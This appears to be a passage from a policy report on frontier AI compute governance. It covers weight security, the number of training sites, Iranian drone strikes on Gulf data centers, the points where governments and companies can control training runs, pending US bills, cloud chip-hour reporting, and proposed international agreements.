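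Storing model weights at a foreign site exposes them to the host government, which can pressure local staff or seize the building. Spreading sites across several American states hardly changes which governments could reach the weights. RAND warns that companies find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use the power of the state on their own soil. US export licenses can require security measures at foreign sites, but they can't physically stop a host government from taking those sites over.

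### After the model is released

Concentrating training in fewer data centers does little to prevent theft of a model's weights when the developer later copies them to many sites to serve users, because a thief can wait for those copies. Suppose training lasts 100 days, the developer then serves the model from 40 sites for a year, and each site has an independent 1 percent yearly risk of theft. The risk of theft during training is 1.4 percent with five sites and 6.1 percent with 23. Over training and serving combined, it is 34 percent with five training sites and 37 percent with 23.

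Security matters much more for a model that the developer never releases, or uses internally for months before release. These may be the most important models to protect, because Google and Anthropic both recommend SL4 for models that could automate AI research. A company could use such a model in its own laboratories without releasing it.

A developer can also serve its most dangerous models from fewer, better-protected sites. RAND recommends developing special hardware that would work much like the secure modules that now protect encryption keys, so that models in everyday use can be secured at SL5.

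### Drone strikes on Gulf data centers

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and within days Iranian drones hit American-owned data centers. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones directly struck two Amazon facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters described the UAE strike as the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data center.

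Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. According to *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf’s AI Boom* (2026), the Guard later published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, and it also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE.

Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain have been slow to recover from the Iranian strikes. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September Amazon gave up on restoring data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones. Cloud companies group their data centers into separate zones so that one zone can take over if another fails. In Bahrain the strikes damaged several zones, and Amazon's whole cloud region there was effectively offline.

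Most customers had moved their work to Amazon's other regions by then. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that many government agencies, banks and hospitals had to wait out the disruption because they must keep their data inside the country. Sites in other countries are useful as backups only if the law allows customers to use them.

The damaged Amazon buildings were not AI data centers, but the war has made AI projects in the Gulf riskier. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease for its planned one-fifth share of the 5 GW complex in Abu Dhabi, and that the deal appeared to have stalled. The war is a plausible reason, though OpenAI hasn't said why.

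Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) concluded that even a long conflict probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI compute unless it escalated dramatically. Gas prices had risen about 70 percent in Europe and Asia but had stayed stable in the United States. Chipmakers could afford expensive power, since electricity cost TSMC less than 3 percent of its revenue.

Epoch rated the risk to Gulf data centers as medium to high but doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers. It thought losing Gulf investment, worth tens of billions of dollars a year, could matter more. Total AI capital spending, by comparison, might soon pass $1 trillion.

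Epoch's conclusion still looks right for the world as a whole. Stargate UAE's projected 2 million H100e would be less than 1 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2028, so cancelling it would hardly change the forecast. The outlook for the Gulf is less clear. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, called it misguided to declare the Gulf's AI plans dead, but that was in May, before the news about OpenAI's lease.

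### Blackouts and storms

American sites are far from Iranian drones, but neighboring sites can still fail together. In February 2021, a winter storm left millions of Texas homes without power, some for days. Backup generators may keep a data center running for only a few hours, according to Marks in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, and the largest AI sites often have too few to run at full load. One storm or grid failure could stop all three giant sites planned in and around Abilene.

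Spreading compute across more sites leaves the average loss from outages unchanged. If each site has a 1 percent yearly chance of a long outage, a developer can expect to lose the use of 1 percent of its capacity, whether it has one site or 23. An outage at a single site stops everything, while with 23 equal and independent sites the chance of at least one outage rises to 20.6 percent but each outage removes only about 4 percent of capacity. A lockstep run that needs every site would therefore stop more often if it were spread out, and dispersal would help it only if it could continue on the remaining sites.

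### How many sites

A developer can afford better guards and stricter inspections at three sites than at 23. SL4 and SL5 may also require changes to how companies build data centers, and these changes are easier to make at a few new sites than at dozens of old ones.

Protecting a site against missiles is much harder. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But a gigawatt site still needs cooling equipment on the surface, and its power usually arrives on exposed lines.

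The first few extra sites provide most of the resilience. The table again assumes that each site has a 1 percent risk of theft and a 1 percent risk of a long outage each year, and that these risks are independent.

| Sites | At least one theft | Long outage at every site in the same year | Capacity left after one outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% | none |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.0001% | 67% |
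| 23 | 20.6% | practically zero | 96% |

The resilience figures hold only if the sites are far enough apart to have different weather and separate power supplies. A developer that only wants to avoid losing the model can keep an encrypted backup elsewhere instead of running a second training site. Storing the keys separately means the backup adds little risk of theft.

A developer can more easily protect unreleased weights and control who enters its buildings if it has few sites. Having many sites helps keep services running and limits the damage from an attack or a blackout. The number of sites makes little difference to the security of training methods. For an unreleased frontier model, two or three well-guarded sites in different regions of the same country are probably the best compromise. Models that serve the public can run at many more sites, as long as the developer is prepared for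 the weights to be stolen from the least secure one.

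## Which governments and companies can control frontier training

Most laws on frontier AI apply to the company that trains or sells a model, so a developer can't escape them just by training in another country. The US government has more control than any other because most of the leading developers, cloud companies and chip sellers are American. Other governments can set conditions for selling a model in their own markets, but few could stop a training run.

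### Four points of control

A government can make rules for the developer, the owner of the data center, the seller of the chips, or anything that happens on its own territory. All of these come under US law at a site like Colossus 2, in Tennessee, but they can come under different governments at a foreign site.

Suppose OpenAI trained a model at Stargate UAE, the planned site in Abu Dhabi, on Nvidia chips that the Emirati company G42 owned.

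| Point of control | In this case | What a government can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI (US) | order it to stop, fine it | enter the building |
| Data center owner | G42 (UAE) | make it cut off the tenant | reach copies of the model elsewhere |
| Chip seller | Nvidia (US) | block new chips | take back installed ones |
| Territory | UAE | inspect, cut the power, seize the site | stop OpenAI from training elsewhere |

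The United States has authority over OpenAI and Nvidia, and the UAE has authority over G42 and the site. Either government could stop OpenAI's run by itself. Stopping the work altogether would be harder for the US if the UAE wanted it to continue. OpenAI's engineers would have to obey a US order, and so would Oracle, which is to help operate the site. But the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, perhaps with a copy of the partly trained weights, and the UAE could try to finish the training with other people.

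Blocking chip sales is too slow to stop a training run that has already begun. The first 200 MW of the site could hold about 180,000 H100e. At a third of peak speed, these chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in several US rules, in about ten days. An export ban affects what the site can do a few years later, when its chips are out of date.

### What each law applies to

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Applies to | Would training abroad escape it? |
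|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | in force | models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | no, if the developer sells the model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | in force | developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | no, if the developer does business in California |
| FRONTIER Act | federal bill | developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | no, if the developer does business in the US |
| MONITOR Act | federal bill | advanced models before release | probably not, if the release is in the US |
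| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | frontier models before internal or external use | probably not, for US companies |
| China's AI law | in preparation | undecided | unknown |

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Colossus 2 could perform that much computation in about three hours. The Act applies wherever the model was trained, so a developer can avoid it only by keeping the model off the European market.

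SB 53 places its duties on the developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists features the law shares with similar laws in other states, including published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks, both among US states and internationally. If that continues, a developer that moves will often face similar duties in its new location.

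*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists an early draft of China's planned law among the measures that tie extra scrutiny to training compute, but the final law could take another approach. China's 2023 rules on generative AI resemble the EU's law in one respect, which is that they apply to services for the public in China.

### The three federal proposals

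All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who tests the models and at what stage.

The MONITOR Act would require a license before an advanced model's release, and independent organizations would do the checks. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organizations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The most detailed account of it, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes the July version. That version covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has started training a model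 above 10²⁶ operations, wherever the chips are.

If a license applies only at release, a company could train a model, use it only to automate its own research and never need approval. The SAFE AI Act covers this case. The July version of the FRONTIER Act did too, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The SAFE AI Act would also be the only one of the three to address the pace of development directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or the inputs they use for development. Those inputs include compute, so the government could in effect cap a company's training runs. The law would reach runs abroad if the cap applied to a developer's total compute, but a cap on each data center would be easy to evade.

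The SAFE AI Act's timing is a serious weakness. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once. If the world's AI compute keeps tripling every year, it will be about five times larger by then. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could act sooner.

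A developer could try to escape US oversight by moving the whole company abroad, but that is much harder than renting chips there, because its staff, investors and customers are mostly in the United States. It might also need export licenses for chips it could previously use freely. A fine of $1 million a day would do little to deter a foreign developer that never had US staff or assets, because the government couldn't collect it.

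### Counting by model or by building

Developers can't get around a threshold on a model's total FLOP by splitting the work among many sites. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, counted compute from the whole original training run and any later substantial modification.

A 2023 executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used a hardware threshold. Cloud companies had to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak. The order counted only machines in a single data center, so a developer could have linked two clusters of 40,000 H100s in separate data centers by fiber without crossing the threshold. The export rule of November 2026 avoids this mistake for Chinese customers by counting linked data centers together.

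Counting by model makes regulators depend on the developer for the number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, US and UK had all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let the regulator raise its threshold but not lower it, which would be a problem if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

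### Cloud companies and chip sellers as intermediaries

Developers that rent chips depend on a cloud company that can see who they are and how many chips they use. Because ownership is concentrated, a government could reach most large customers by regulating five companies.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which a cloud company would check who owns a customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. The company would then keep a running count of the customer's chip-hours, which would trigger warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. The count would not give the company access to the customer's data or code.

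At a third of peak speed, one H100 performs about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour ≈ 42 million chip-hours

If the warning came at half of this, or 21 million hours, a customer could avoid triggering it by dividing the work among three cloud companies and using only 14 million hours at each, unless the companies combined their counts. A shared register is feasible with five companies but much harder with fifty. Smaller providers would have to take part too, because the 29 percent of compute outside the top five is more than 14 million H100e if the world total is about 50 million, which is enough for many frontier training runs.

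A cloud company can also refuse service, which is the fastest control available over rented chips because the company can disconnect a customer almost immediately. A chip seller can refuse only future deliveries, but this also affects developers that own their hardware. Belfield would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight, and would use a registry of individual chips and random audits to discourage resale.

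The privacy objection is that usage records reveal a lot about a business. A cloud company can infer from a sudden jump in chip-hours that a customer is preparing a large model, and the cloud company may compete with that customer. Counting only chip-hours reveals less, but a regulator then can't learn what the customer is training. Any check on the purpose of the work has to be more intrusive.

Belfield argues that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, so the cost of complying with oversight would be a small fraction of what they already spend. The burden would be heavier for small cloud companies if they had to check every customer who might one day become large. A high threshold for checks would spare them but make it easier for customers to avoid checks by splitting their work.

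Conflicts of interest are the most serious objection. Google and SpaceX train their own models on their own chips, so they have no outside supplier to report on them. Both also rent chips to Anthropic, a rival, and might be too quick to report it. Oracle has the opposite incentive, because cutting off OpenAI would leave Oracle paying for five giant sites without a customer.

Sellers also have a reason not to look too closely at where their chips go. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at congressional hearings in December 2026 that he had been unaware of chips going to China through the cloud company Megaspeed, according to Hashim and colleagues. Whatever the investigations find, a seller that earns billions from each large order shouldn't be the only one checking. Intermediaries can provide useful records, but someone with less money at stake should decide whether to stop a run.

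### Few countries, but rivals

The United States and China together have about 82 percent of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most of it. The supply chain also favors control, because many of its steps have only one to three manufacturers. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each of the goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

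The two governments are also rivals, and they would give up different things under an equal limit on training. The United States would lose its lead, and China would have to let inspectors into an industry it keeps largely hidden. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

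People inside the industry have also supported an agreement. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

Countries with little compute have little bargaining power. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu mapped where the big public cloud companies offer AI chips. They call countries with chips suited to training "Compute North", countries with chips suited mainly to running finished models "Compute South", and countries with neither "Compute Deserts". A Compute South government can set rules for models that run in local data centers, but it has no training site to inspect or shut down.

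A country in the North doesn't necessarily have control, because an American company may own the local data center and decide who uses it. The European Union has a small share of compute but still has influence, because its market is too valuable for most developers to abandon and the chip-equipment maker ASML is based in the Netherlands. Most countries have neither advantage, and a developer could withdraw from a small market if it disliked the rules there.

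### Two plans for an international regime

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement on superintelligence that would stop frontier training. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the compute used for Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

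The plan would require owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. A permitted cluster of 16 H100s running at a third of peak speed could reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about 11 days, but would need about three years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. A hundred such clusters linked over the internet could in theory reach the upper limit in 11 days. The plan therefore also needs to prevent hidden cooperation between small clusters, and it would restrict research that makes verification harder.

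Gathering chips into monitored facilities would also create a few large targets for an attack, and governments would have to find the chips first.

Belfield's plan lets frontier training continue and starts with the United States and its allies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an international agency would check that the national rules met a common standard. Only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Eventually the allies might move their largest training runs into a joint public-private project with very strict security. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

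The main disagreement is whether governments can tell a safe training run from a dangerous one. Belfield expects developers to make a case that each run is acceptably safe, much as operators do for nuclear power plants. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think nobody, including a regulator, yet knows how to make very advanced AI safe. If they are right, approval from Belfield's agency would mean little, because the agency could be certifying something it doesn't understand.

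The plans also have different weaknesses. An allied group would be easier to form, because the United States and its partners already control most of the chip supply. But it would leave out China, which makes some of its own chips and would have a strong reason to make more. A US–China agreement would include the two most important countries, but neither has shown that it would accept the inspections. Belfield's plan also depends on frontier training remaining huge and expensive, and Belfield concedes that distributed training or much better algorithms would weaken the case for it.

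### The case against relying on concentration

A government that can stop dangerous training runs can also stop harmless ones, or favor companies that support it. The superintelligence agreement acknowledges that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but considers the risk lower than on the current path. Export licenses give the United States similar power over other countries, since it can withhold chips for reasons unrelated to safety.

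Legal limits can reduce this danger at home. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a final emergency order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days. The developer could challenge the order in court, and the government would have to justify it at a hearing. These protections are valuable, but they mostly help American developers and give little say to others affected, such as a foreign hospital that loses access to a model.

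Large companies may also gain too much influence over the rules. Regulators need the companies' expertise, and a licensing system that suits Google could shut out newcomers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act protects smaller firms by putting its heaviest duties on developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years and have revenue above $5 billion. But those developers would hire the organizations that assess them. Under the bill, a yearly report would cover whether these organizations stay independent, but it could reveal a problem without fixing it. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would at least not depend on the developer for fees.

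Relying on concentration also gives other countries a reason to end it. Each time the United States withholds chips, China, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union have more reason to develop their own supply. A government that uses its leverage often may have less of it later, so it makes sense to withhold chips only in serious cases and to offer countries something in return for cooperating.

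### Shared compute and shared control

One response is to give more people access to compute while keeping oversight of the largest runs. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes public programs that do this, including the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC. The BigScience project used publicly funded supercomputers to train large language models that anyone can download.

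These public compute programs are far from the frontier. If each of the 24,000 chips in Germany's JUPITER supercomputer matches an H100, the whole machine would need about 73 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and no other researcher could use it in that time. Colossus 2 could do the same computation in a little over a day. Garrido-Merchán treats frontier compute as one of the hardest resources to share, because each user leaves less for the others. Public compute can still help universities and smaller states test models and train their own experts, which would make them less dependent on what companies tell them.

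Another reply is to share control of the regime itself. Belfield argues that an allied project would have more legitimacy than one run by a single country or company, and that an international agency should distribute benefits as well as enforce rules. Adding members would make abuse harder but would also slow decisions. The superintelligence agreement keeps its council small so that the council can change the rules quickly. A reasonable compromise might let a few states order an emergency halt but require a much wider vote to keep it in place.

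### How dispersal would shift control

In the main forecast for 2031, the United States still hosts about two-thirds of the world's AI compute and the top five owners together still hold about two-thirds, so control would stay mostly where it is. At the low end of the forecast, both shares fall to about half. Other host governments could then inspect or seize a much larger share of the world's compute, and the United States would depend more on its power over developers and chip sellers.

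That power would last as long as the hosts needed American chips. Because chips need replacing every few years, the threat of a refusal would remain serious even after a site had opened. The threat would be much weaker if China could export competitive chips in large numbers. This looks unlikely for several years, because Huawei's output is so small and China needs those chips at home. But such exports would weaken the United States' position more than the opening of a dozen Gulf data centers full of Nvidia chips would.

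Wider ownership of chips would affect oversight even if every chip stayed in the United States. If OpenAI and Anthropic bought their own hardware, no cloud company would count their chip-hours, and regulators would have to rely on the developers' reports and the sellers' records.

Internet-wide training would weaken these rules the most, because it might leave no single company to regulate. A government that wanted to stop a run might have to act against the contributors one by one, and many of them would be in other countries. The largest such run of 2025 used at most about a seventeenth of the EU threshold. If these runs kept growing 20-fold a year, which is doubtful, they would reach the EU threshold around the end of 2026 and California's in the second half of 2027.
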